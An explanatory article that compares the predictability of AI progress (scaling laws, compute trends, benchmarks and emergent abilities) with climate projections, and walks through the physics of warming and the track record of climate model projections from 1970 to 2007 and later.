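# How predictable AI progress is, compared with global warming

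## What is being compared

Climate scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers both publish forecasts that run years or decades ahead. Many of the climate forecasts are now old enough to check, and most have held up. NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right* reports that 10 of 17 global temperature projections developed between 1970 and 2007 closely matched what followed, and that 14 did once reviewers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual drivers of climate. AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

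There is nonetheless reason to think that AI progress could be forecast in a similar way. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. When developers train them with more computing power and data, their average error falls along a smooth curve that researchers describe with a formula called a scaling law. The question is whether someone who knows how much computing power AI companies will use can work out what their systems will be able to do, as someone who knows future emissions can work out roughly how much the planet will warm.

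### Predictions, projections and scenarios

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, while a projection is a claim about what will happen if certain inputs follow an assumed path, called the scenario. A bank that tells a saver that £1,000 will grow to £1,344 in ten years at 3% interest has made a projection, and "3% every year" is its scenario. If the rate turns out to be 1% in all ten years, the saver ends up with about £1,105 because the scenario was wrong, even though the bank's formula was sound. If the rate stays at 3% and the account still holds only £1,105, the formula is wrong. Anyone who judges an old forecast has to distinguish errors in the scenario from errors in the formula.

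Long-range climate work mostly takes this conditional form. The Climate Data Hub, a reference site of the agricultural research network CGIAR, defines a climate projection as a simulation "conditional on a specific emissions scenario" and warns readers not to take it for a prediction. Climate modellers do not claim to know how much coal people will burn in 2050, so they calculate the warming for several possible amounts. One well-known scenario is business as usual. *AR6 WGI AnnexVII*, a glossary from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, defines this as no policies beyond those already in place and social and economic development in line with recent trends.

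AI forecasters work with scenarios too. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources that go into AI, published *AI in 2030*, a long study of what will follow if the growth of AI computing continues to 2030. This is a business-as-usual projection, but *AI in 2030* also argues that present trends will most likely continue, which makes the projection a prediction. Climate modellers usually decline to say which of their scenarios is most likely.

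### The quantities

The main measure of global warming is global mean surface temperature, the average temperature near the surface of the whole Earth. Scientists report it as a change from a baseline period (NASA often uses the average for 1951 to 1980) rather than as an absolute temperature. A thermometer that always reads too high by the same amount can still track warming, because the error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another.

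This quantity describes climate, which is the statistics of weather over a long period, by convention 30 years. We can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a given July afternoon. According to the IPCC glossary, tiny differences in the starting state of a chaotic system grow into large ones, which limits any forecast of its exact state on a given date, but its statistics may still be predictable from changes in the conditions that act on it.

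AI has no single headline quantity. On the input side stands training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. It resembles the total fuel that a car has burned on a journey: it measures how much went in, and says nothing direct about where the car ended up. (People in the industry also say "compute" for the machines themselves.)

Training loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does a small version of the same job. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the one that actually came:

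loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that gives the right word a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that word, and a model that gives it one tenth scores 2.30. Lower scores are better. A model that was always certain and right would score zero, but no real model can achieve this because human writing is not fully predictable.

Most people care about how well a model does downstream tasks, such as translating a letter or finding an error in a spreadsheet, not about training loss for its own sake. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score different AI systems. A benchmark is like the written part of a driving test. Every candidate answers questions from the same bank, so the examiner can compare candidates, but a high score doesn't prove that someone can drive.

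A newer measure is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has popularised. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human would need. At that rate, a system with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a skilled human four hours, though it may finish such a task in a few minutes. Systems tend to succeed less often at longer tasks, so a stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon.

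### What makes a forecast skilful

A forecaster in the Sahara who announces every evening that tomorrow will be dry will nearly always be right, and deserves no credit for it. Meteorologists therefore ask whether a forecast has skill, meaning that it comes closer to the truth than a naive rule that anyone could apply without knowledge of the subject. A common way to put this as a number is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the naive rule)

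A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the naive rule scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The score therefore depends on which naive rule is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scientist projected 0.5 °C of warming over some period and the world warmed by 0.6 °C, an error of 0.1 °C. The rule "no change" would be off by 0.6 °C, so the projection's skill against it is about 0.83. Extending the earlier trend might have given 0.4 °C, which is off by only 0.2 °C, and against that rule the same projection has a skill of 0.5.

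The textbook chapter *Forecasting* describes both kinds of rule for AI. Zeroth-order forecasting assumes that tomorrow will look much like today and averages similar past cases. First-order forecasting finds a trend and extends it. Which rule is harder to beat depends on the subject. In the 1970s the Earth had been cooling for a few decades, according to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, quoted by NASA. Extending that trend would have meant predicting more cooling, so a model that predicted warming could easily do better. AI has been improving fast for years, so a forecast of no change is easy to beat, and the real test is whether a forecaster can do better than extending the trend.

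Forecasts of AI progress can be judged against more than one baseline. METR describes time horizons as doubling at a steady rate. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data, with the steepest point in June 2025, though it acknowledges that a plateau is not certain. The two curves give very different forecasts from the same data, so whether a forecaster looks skilful could depend on which one is the baseline.

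Writers at Epoch AI hold that AI forecasts should extend existing trends unless there is an obvious reason not to. That may well be the best available method. A forecast made this way can show skill against a forecast of "no change", but it can only do better than the trend itself if it adds something, such as a correct account of how more compute turns into particular abilities, or of when a trend will bend.

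### The case that AI is forecastable, and the case that it is not

Epoch AI makes the fullest argument for forecasting AI from its inputs, in a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. The compute used for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch sees no compelling obstacle to further growth before 2030 from limits on money, chips, data or electricity. If compute grows fourfold a year, the largest models of 2030 will use roughly a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025. More compute should improve performance, at least on benchmarks where models have already begun to improve, because once scaling starts to help with a task, it usually continues to help. Better systems earn more money, which pays for more compute.

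One objection is that new ideas, not bigger computers, drive AI progress. Epoch AI replies that the most valuable new ideas have been general methods for using more compute, so ideas and scale advance together. It still calls this a key uncertainty, because abilities could improve faster than projected if compute is not the bottleneck.

Doubters usually accept that loss falls smoothly, but deny that this makes it possible to predict what a model will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that loss on a broad range of text is predictable but specific abilities are not. They reason that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change abruptly while the overall loss changes smoothly, much as a national economy can grow at a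 steady 2% in a year when one town's only factory closes. Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and the smaller models' scores gave no sign that it was coming.

Epoch AI concedes much of this. If models score no better than chance on a benchmark, it is hard to tell how much more compute they will need before they start to improve. Similarly, a pupil who guesses every answer in a multiple-choice test gets about the same mark in March as in May, and the marks do not show when she will begin to understand.

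The other half of the doubters' case is that methods change. Carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2050 just as it does now, whereas AI developers keep changing the process that forecasters are trying to extrapolate. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, brought sudden gains on several benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that many researchers had expected some advance of this sort, but it also describes breakthroughs in areas where AI struggles as "inherently hard to predict". AI systems may also speed up AI research, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) identifies such loops of self-improvement as a particular reason why reliable forecasts are hard to produce. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider a very wide range of paths plausible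 up to 2030, in which progress could slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Their disagreement is about how well anyone can predict, a few years ahead, which useful tasks AI will do and how reliably. Neither disputes that training loss has so far been predictable. Epoch AI does not claim to know when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task, and writes that the growth of compute cannot answer that question.

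### Who has compared AI with climate

Few prominent researchers seem to have compared the predictability of AI progress and global warming in print, and those who have gave it only a sentence or two. Ganguli and colleagues come closest, writing that overall progress can be smooth while progress on particular abilities is abrupt, for the same reason that "daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages". In this analogy, training loss corresponds to the seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather.

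The comparison with temperature is helpful up to a point. A seasonal average is calculated from daily temperatures and has the same unit, whereas training loss is not an average of test scores. An odd day is also soon followed by ordinary ones, but developers don't expect a new ability in a larger model to disappear the next day. The paper offers the comparison as an intuition and states that it is not clear when or why abilities appear abruptly.

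In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with forecasting in older fields. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Weather forecasters and economists, they write, have competing research groups and decades of refinement behind them, while AGI forecasting "more closely resembles early-stage climate projection" because the stakes are high, the dynamics are poorly understood, and the events are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback. They want outsiders to test influential AI forecasts as rigorously as climate models are tested. Language models drafted most of the paper under the researchers' direction and review, which is a reason not to put much weight on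 its exact wording.

A resemblance to early climate projection is not necessarily bad news for AI forecasters, since several early climate projections were good. But the people who made those projections knew why carbon dioxide warms the planet. AI forecasters still have no insight into why scaling laws work or whether they might stop, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on extrapolating trends.

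## The physics behind a warming projection

Scientists project warming through a chain of calculations. They estimate how much of the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people emit will stay in the air, how strongly the extra gas will upset the Earth's energy balance, how much the planet must warm to restore that balance, and how long the ocean will delay the warming. Some of these estimates rest on laboratory measurements, while others depend on processes, above all in clouds, that modellers can only approximate.

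### From emissions to radiative forcing

Plants and seawater take up a large part of the CO2 that people emit. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), an assessment for the US National Academy of Sciences, reported that fossil fuels had released about 78 billion tons of carbon since 1958. The atmosphere had gained 42 billion tons, which raised its CO2 concentration from 314 to 334 parts per million (ppm). Nobody knew how much more carbon people had released by clearing forests, so the exact share of all emissions that had stayed in the air was unknown. That share can also change, because seawater absorbs CO2 less readily as the concentration rises. By 2025 the global average had reached 425.6 ppm, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues), an annual update that follows the IPCC's methods.

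Sunlight warms the ground, and the ground sends energy back towards space as infrared radiation. CO2 absorbs part of this radiation and emits its own. When the concentration goes up, the radiation that finally escapes comes from higher, colder air, which emits less, so the Earth takes in more energy than it gives off. Scientists call the size of this disturbance radiative forcing and express it in watts per square metre (W/m²). For CO2 a simple approximation works well:

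forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C0)

Here C0 is the old concentration and C the new one. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 W/m², the value that *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) uses for doubled CO2. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 300 to 600 ppm has the same effect as going from 600 to 1,200. Each added ppm has less effect than the one before because, at the wavelengths that CO2 absorbs best, the gas already in the air blocks nearly everything, and extra gas acts mainly at the edges of that band.

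The formula implies that the 15.6 ppm rise in CO2 concentration between 2019 and 2025 added 0.20 W/m² of forcing. Forster and colleagues, who calculate forcing in more detail, raised their figure for CO2 by 0.21 W/m² over the same years.

Scientists needed decades to reach this precision. *Basic Radiation Calculations* (2024), part of the American Institute of Physics' history of climate science, reports that nobody could trust the results of the early radiation calculations. They looked solid only by the late 1970s, and only for idealised cases. In 1979 Charney and colleagues put the forcing from doubled CO2 at about 4 W/m², give or take 25%. They had relatively high confidence in this number because researchers had tested the methods behind it against laboratory measurements. The IPCC's 1995 report still used 4.37 W/m², and its next report cut this to 3.7.

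### Manabe and Wetherald's column of air

We cannot work out how much the surface will warm from the forcing alone. In 1963 the physicist Fritz Möller tried to calculate the warming, but his answers varied widely with his assumptions, and he concluded that the theory linking CO2 to climate had become "very questionable" (Mitchell, *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*). Möller had balanced the energy flows at the ground and overlooked convection, in which rising warm air carries heat upwards. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) explains that the ground and the lower atmosphere exchange heat so readily that neither can warm much without the other. The temperature therefore depends on the balance at the top of the atmosphere between incoming sunlight and the energy that leaves for space.

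The first physically sound estimate came four years later, from Manabe and Wetherald (1967), in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity*. They modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air representing the global average. For each layer, they calculated how much radiation water vapour, CO2 and ozone absorb and emit, using the best laboratory data of the time. Real air overturns when it is much warmer below than above, so wherever the calculated temperature fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, they adjusted it to fall at that rate. They repeated these steps until the column gave off as much energy as it took in, then changed the amount of CO2 and ran the calculation again.

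Manabe and Wetherald also had to decide how the amount of water vapour would change with temperature. Water vapour is a strong greenhouse gas, and warm air can hold more of it than cold air. They kept relative humidity fixed, so the air always held the same percentage of the most vapour it could hold at its temperature. A warmer column therefore contained more vapour, which warmed it further. Their evidence was that relative humidity changes only modestly between summer and winter. When they fixed the absolute amount of vapour instead, the surface temperature was only about half as sensitive to CO2.

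The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021), a diagram from the year Manabe shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, shows the results. Doubling CO2 from 300 to 600 ppm warmed the surface by 2.36 °C, and halving it to 150 ppm cooled the surface by 2.28 °C. The two changes are nearly equal in size, as expected if forcing rises with the logarithm of CO2 concentration. With more CO2, the column's lower atmosphere warmed while its upper atmosphere cooled, a pattern nobody had put into it. A brighter Sun should have warmed both. Satellites and other instruments have since recorded the upper-atmosphere cooling, although ozone loss caused some of it.

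The figure of 2.36 °C is close to today's best estimate of 3 °C, but partly by luck. Jeevanjee and colleagues point out that Manabe and Wetherald left out changes in clouds and ice, which should have made their result too low, but that errors in their radiation calculation, which Manabe later corrected, raised it. Their treatment of humidity has held up better, and is supported by several generations of models and a range of observations.

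### Feedbacks and climate sensitivity

A feedback is a change that warming causes and that in turn adds to the warming or reduces it. Water vapour is the strongest known example. Melting snow and ice is another, because the darker ground or sea underneath absorbs more sunlight. If f stands for the combined strength of all feedbacks, then

warming = warming without feedbacks ÷ (1 − f)

Without feedbacks, doubled CO2 would warm the surface by about 1.2 °C, roughly half of Manabe and Wetherald's result. A feedback factor f of 0.5 doubles this to 2.4 °C. Raising f to 0.6 adds 0.6 °C, for a total of 3.0 °C, and raising it to 0.7 adds another 1.0 °C, for a total of 4.0 °C. An error in estimating one feedback therefore changes the projected warming more when the other feedbacks are stronger.

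Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that doubled CO2 would cause once the climate had fully adjusted. In July 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney and eight colleagues met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to estimate it. The more realistic models available gave between 2 and 3.5 °C. The group settled on 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way. They chose a wider range than the models' because every model simplified the physics. They also looked for overlooked effects that could make the warming negligible, and found none.

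Their range hardly moved for decades. *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017) reports that the IPCC kept 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1990 and 1995, with a slightly lower best estimate of 2.5 °C. The range was still the same in 2001, and the models behind the 2007 report gave values from 2.1 to 4.4 °C. The IPCC did not narrow its range until 2021, when it used several independent lines of evidence that researchers had combined to arrive at 2.5 to 4 °C. This range was half as wide as the one from 42 years earlier, with the same central estimate of 3 °C.

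Clouds are the main reason this took so long. Low, thick clouds mostly cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin ones mostly warm it by trapping infrared radiation. Warming can alter how many clouds form, how high they sit and how much light they reflect. The Earth reflects roughly 100 W/m² of sunlight, much of it from clouds, so a change of less than 4% in that reflection would be about as large as the forcing from a doubling of CO2. Charney's group judged that an increase in low or middle-level cloud could reduce the warming, but that water vapour would have the stronger effect.

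### The delay caused by the ocean

The ocean slows global warming because it takes a long time to heat up. Before 1979, scientists usually assumed that only the top 70 metres or so warmed quickly, and that the air would come into balance with this layer within about a decade. Charney's group thought deeper water might absorb far more heat and delay the warming by several decades. They warned that people might get no clear signal until a substantial change in climate was already inevitable.

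The ocean stored about 91% of the extra energy that the Earth gained between 1971 and 2018, according to Forster and colleagues, while the atmosphere stored 1%. From 2013 to 2025 the Earth took in an average of 1.12 W/m² more than it gave off. This surplus means that the planet has not fully responded to the gases already in the air and would keep warming for some time even if the forcing stopped rising.

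A projection for the next few decades therefore needs a smaller number than the equilibrium sensitivity. The transient climate response is the warming at the moment when CO2 has doubled, if the concentration rises by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. It leads to a simple rule, which rearranges a formula that Hausfather and colleagues use to compare models with observations:

warming = transient response × forcing ÷ 3.7

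The rule works when forcing changes gradually and the deep ocean stays at roughly the same temperature. It fails for a volcanic eruption, because the dust clears before the surface has fully responded.

### A worked example

In 1970 the air held about 326 ppm of CO2. The rise to 425.6 ppm in 2025 gives a forcing of 5.35 × ln(425.6 ÷ 326), or 1.43 W/m². With a transient response of 1.8 °C, a typical modern value, the rule gives about 0.7 °C of warming from CO2 alone (1.8 × 1.43 ÷ 3.7).

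The world has warmed by more than that, about 1.1 °C since 1970. Hausfather puts the observed rise between 1970 and 2016 at 0.85 °C, and Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity has added warming at 0.27 °C per decade since then. CO2 therefore accounts for a little under two-thirds of the warming, and other causes account for about 0.4 °C.

Methane, nitrous oxide and several industrial gases also trap heat. Aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel and vegetation, mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. The table applies the same rule to Forster and colleagues' figures for the forcings since 1750.

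| Cause | Forcing, 1750 to 2025 (W/m²) | Warming by the rule (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 | 2.37 | 1.2 |
| Methane, nitrous oxide and halogenated gases | 1.21 | 0.6 |
| Ozone | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Aerosols | −0.96 | −0.5 |
| All other human causes together | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Total | 3.10 | 1.5 |

The observed temperature in 2025 was 1.39 °C above the average for 1850 to 1900, so the rule's estimate is slightly high. An exact match would be surprising, because the forcings start a century earlier than the temperatures and include some quick adjustments in the atmosphere that the figure of 3.7 W/m² leaves out. Also, 0.11 W/m² of the forcing appeared only between 2024 and 2025, when fires and other burning of vegetation put much less smoke into the air.

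Causes other than CO2 add up to 0.73 W/m² in the table, or nearly 0.4 °C of warming. This would explain the gap since 1970 if most of it came after that year. However, Hausfather judged in 2017 that the other gases and the aerosols had largely cancelled each other out since 1970, which would leave much of the gap unexplained unless the transient response is higher than 1.8 °C. Aerosol cooling has weakened since then. Ships, for example, cut their sulphur dioxide emissions from 10.4 to 2.0 million tonnes a year when limits on sulphur in marine fuel took effect in 2020. But the aerosol figure is too uncertain to show whether these causes explain the gap. Its plausible range, from −1.58 to −0.40 W/m², corresponds to a difference of almost 0.6 °C, which is larger than the gap.

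### Approximation and tuning

Full climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculate how air, water, heat and radiation move between them. The NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published one of the first modern examples in 1988. Its boxes were stacked in nine layers, and each measured 8 degrees of latitude by 10 degrees of longitude, or around 900 by 1,100 kilometres near the equator. Later models have much smaller boxes, but most are still far larger than a single cloud.

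Modellers represent what happens inside a box with simplified formulas called parameterisations. One formula might set how humid a box must be, on average, before part of it fills with cloud. Neither theory nor measurement fixes the best value exactly, so modellers choose one that makes the simulated climate resemble the real one, which is called tuning. Manabe and Wetherald did something similar but simpler when they took their limit of 6.5 °C per kilometre from the real atmosphere instead of calculating the movement of air.

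Tuning makes it harder to judge a model by how well it reproduces the past. Hausfather writes that modellers' knowledge of historical temperatures can influence their choices about clouds and aerosols, even though they don't fit their models directly to those temperatures. Hausfather and colleagues also warn that simulations of the past are not always independent of tuning. A projection published before the warming took place is a better test, because modellers could not have tuned their model to later temperatures.

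The parts of the calculation that rest on measurement are much more certain than the parts that modellers adjust. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty in the forcing from CO2 at about 12% either way. For the effect of aerosols on clouds, the strongest cooling they consider plausible is six times the weakest. The water vapour feedback lies in between, because Manabe and Wetherald assumed it and later observations supported the assumption.

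The radiation calculation and the water vapour feedback alone give more than 2 °C of warming for doubled CO2, so tuning did not produce the basic result. The treatment of clouds then largely determines where the estimate falls between about 2.5 and 4 °C. Tuning does not settle the exact amount of warming, and offsetting errors can make a poor model look good.

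## How the warming projections of 1970 to 2007 turned out

Hausfather and colleagues tested climate models by comparing their projections, from 1970 onwards, with the warming that followed, and most came close. However, several of the earliest models reached roughly the right temperature because their errors cancelled out, and the newest models fit the warming since 1970 less well than models from about 2004 do.

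### Choosing the projections

Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and the CO2 concentrations behind it. They found eleven, containing 14 projections. Later modelling mostly centred on the IPCC's reports, so they added the main projection from each of the first three (1990, 1995 and 2001), making 17. They also analysed the 2007 report but left it out of the count because ten years of temperatures were too few to tell a trend from natural fluctuations.

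Fixed criteria make it harder for reviewers to select only the successful projections, but they can also exclude failed ones. A paper that forecast cooling without giving future CO2 concentrations could not qualify. The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 separate tests, since three come from one 1988 paper and two from one 1981 paper, and all are compared with the same few decades of temperatures. The reviewers were not outsiders, since one of the four, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his models. They published their data and code, so others can check the results.

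### Allowing for a wrong scenario

Hausfather and colleagues first compared the projected and observed rates of warming from each projection's year of publication through 2017, or through the projection's last year if that came sooner. They called the two rates consistent if the 95% uncertainty range for the difference between them included zero.

This comparison penalises a modeller who understood the physics but guessed wrong about emissions. The group therefore also calculated the implied transient climate response, which is the warming divided by the forcing that caused it, scaled to a doubling of CO2:

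implied response = 3.7 × warming ÷ increase in forcing

As an invented example, suppose a modeller projected 0.8 °C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.6 W/m². That implies 1.85 °C of warming for a doubling of CO₂, which adds about 3.7 W/m². If forcing then rose by only 1.0 W/m² and the world warmed by 0.5 °C, the observed response would be the same. The projection would be 0.3 °C too high because the modeller overestimated forcing, but the modelled response to forcing would be right.

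Nobody knows past forcing exactly, mainly because of aerosols, so the group combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of how forcing had changed. They included only human causes because the calculation does not work for volcanic eruptions. It is also unreliable if a scenario's forcing follows a very different path from the real one.

### The results

Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed rate of warming, four were too high, and three were too low. Fourteen matched the observations on implied response. The table gives each projection's skill relative to a forecast of no change, and the words in brackets mark the projections that failed a test.

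| Projection | Years judged | Skill on rate of warming | Skill on implied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 (too high) |
| Benson 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 (too low) | 0.42 (too low) |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
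| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 (too high) | 0.79 |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 (too high) | 0.82 |
| Hansen 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen 1981, Scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77 (too low) | 0.87 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 (too high) | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 (too high) | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 (too low) | 0.28 (too high) |
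| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| IPCC 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| IPCC 2007 (outside the 17) | 2007–2017 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The average skill is 0.69 on both tests, so a typical projection missed by about 31% of the actual warming. More projections passed once the group allowed for wrong scenarios, but the average did not improve, because most of the projections from 1970 to 1975 score worse on implied response than on temperature, while most of those from 1977 to 1993 score better.

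The naive rule behind these scores is easy to beat in a warming world. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, put the average rate of warming since the 1970s at a fairly steady 0.2 °C per decade. Extending the trend in 1995 or 2001 would also have worked well, so the later IPCC projections had little room to improve on that method. Projections from the early 1970s are the most impressive as forecasts, because there was no warming trend to extend, but their physics is the most doubtful.

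### Errors that cancelled out

Several modellers in the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing without any delay from the ocean, so they projected too much warming per unit of forcing. Manabe, Mitchell, Benson and Broecker also left out greenhouse gases other than CO2, so they projected too little forcing.

To illustrate with round numbers, a modeller who expects 2.4 °C of warming from doubled CO2 when the true transient response is 1.8 °C will project a third too much warming. If the same modeller also leaves out a quarter of the forcing, the two errors cancel (4/3 × 3/4 = 1) and the projection is exactly right. Most early modellers also expected CO2 to rise faster than it did, which made up for some of the gases they left out.

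The clearest case is the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell's projection, which has the second-highest score in the table for temperature but the second-lowest for implied response. Gavin Schmidt explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell overestimated the climate's sensitivity and underestimated the forcing.

Rasool and Schneider's projection failed both tests because their calculation did not let the upper atmosphere adjust to the extra CO2 and left out the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider identified these problems in 1975, and his 1981 projection with Thompson did much better. Sawyer's 1972 projection did well on both temperature and implied response, though Schmidt thinks its accuracy was somewhat lucky.

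The projections of the 1980s are better evidence for the physics. There was still little warming to extrapolate when Hansen and his colleagues published in 1981. Every projection from that decade except Scenario C of 1988 scores between 0.74 and 0.87 on implied response.

### Hansen's 1988 projection and the first IPCC report

Hansen presented his 1988 results to the US Senate, and critics have returned to them ever since. Of his three scenarios, A had high emissions, C had drastic cuts, and B, which he thought was perhaps the most plausible, fell in between. Scenario B projected about 54% more warming between 1988 and 2017 than actually occurred.

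Forcing in Scenario B rose 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Hansen's figures for CO2 were close. Most of the excess came from methane and from halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Since warming is roughly proportional to forcing, we can divide one excess by the other:

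1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21

So if Hansen had used the right forcing, his model would have warmed about 21% too much. This matches the skill score of 0.79 in the table, since 1 − 0.79 is 0.21. The score's uncertainty range is 0.41 to 0.98, which corresponds to an error of between 2% and 59%. The excess could therefore come from uncertainty in the observations, but the test is too imprecise to show that the model had the right sensitivity.

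The method fails for Scenario C. Forcing in that scenario stayed roughly constant after 2000, while the model's climate kept warming in response to earlier emissions. Dividing that warming by such a small increase in forcing gives an implied response that is far too high, even though the physics is the same as in Scenario B.

Roger Pielke Jr, a political scientist who studies climate policy, objected in a comment under Schmidt's article that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He had argued in 2008 that temperatures lay outside the range of all three scenarios, and that the IPCC's successive projections contradicted one another and so could not all be right. The first claim no longer holds. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year, puts observed warming from 1984 to 2025 at 0.23 °C per decade. The rates for Scenarios A, B and C are 0.35, 0.29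 and 0.15 °C, so observed warming falls between B and C. The IPCC's projections can disagree and still rest on sound physics, because they are based on different scenarios. Pielke does have a point about how people use projections. Someone who planned around Scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for about 50% more warming than occurred by 2017, largely because of errors in the scenario's methane figures.

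The IPCC's first report has a similar history. The forcing in its projection rose 55% faster than in reality, and critics have often cited the high warming it projected as a failure. Its skill score of 0.63 implies that the projected warming was about 37% too high. Dividing 1.37 by 1.55 gives 0.88, so with the right forcing the projection would probably have been slightly too low.

### The slowdown of 1998 to 2012

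The surface warmed more slowly from 1998 to 2012 than the models of the time had projected, and some people concluded that global warming had stopped. Internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces by itself, explains much of the slower warming. The best known of these fluctuations is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific every few years that releases heat from the ocean into the air. A strong El Niño made 1998 exceptionally hot, so any trend that starts in that year begins from a high point.

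Foster and Rahmstorf write that the slowdown was never statistically significant. In December 2025, Hausfather wrote in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* that part of the slowdown came from a change in how people measured sea temperatures, and that the effect of internal variability largely disappeared in later years. The slowdown lasted 15 years, which Hausfather considers the shortest period over which it is reasonable to examine a trend.

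### The "hot" models

Since the 1990s, research groups around the world have run their climate models under shared scenarios in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Projects (CMIP). Hausfather compared the last three generations of CMIP models with observations up to 2025.

| Models | Run in about | Average warming rate since 1970 | Recent trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | Close to observed | Too slow; observed rate above the models' range |
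| CMIP5 | 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow; observed rate above the models' range |
| CMIP6, all models | 2020 | 23 to 25% too fast | Close to observed |
| CMIP6 without the hot models | 2020 | Close to observed | Observed rate within the models' range |

Some CMIP6 models project more than 5 °C of warming when CO2 doubles, well above the range that the IPCC considers likely. These "hot" models raise the CMIP6 average, so more detailed physics did not improve the average projection of global warming. In its 2021 report, the IPCC therefore stopped relying on the simple average and produced its own assessed projection. Temperatures in 2025 were almost identical to the central estimate of that projection, according to Carbon Brief's *State of the climate 2025 in top three hottest years on record*.

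Other researchers leave out models whose transient climate response falls outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. The remaining models match past warming well, but this is partly because scientists used observations to set that range. A projection from 1981 is a stronger test because it was made before the warming it is compared with.

Roy Spencer, a climatologist and longstanding critic of the models, has emphasised the hot-model problem. *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) ranks 34 CMIP6 models by their rate of warming, alongside an average of four temperature records, two of which show 0.205 °C per decade. There is little dispute about the facts, and Hausfather also finds that observed trends starting between 1970 and the early 1990s lie towards the low end of the full CMIP6 range. The disagreement is over what this implies. Spencer's ranking counts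 every model equally, including those that the IPCC no longer trusts for this purpose, and a fault in the CMIP6 average does not apply to CMIP3, which has matched the warming since 1970.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US Department of Energy official, objects more broadly that modellers tune their models and that the results still differ widely. A working group that the department appointed in 2025, which included Koonin and Spencer, also concluded that models generally project too much warming. The models do disagree, and their wide spread in sensitivity limits how precisely anyone can project warming. But tuning cannot explain why projections came close to temperatures that nobody had yet recorded, and over the last 15 years the older generations of models have projected too little warming.

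### Has warming accelerated?

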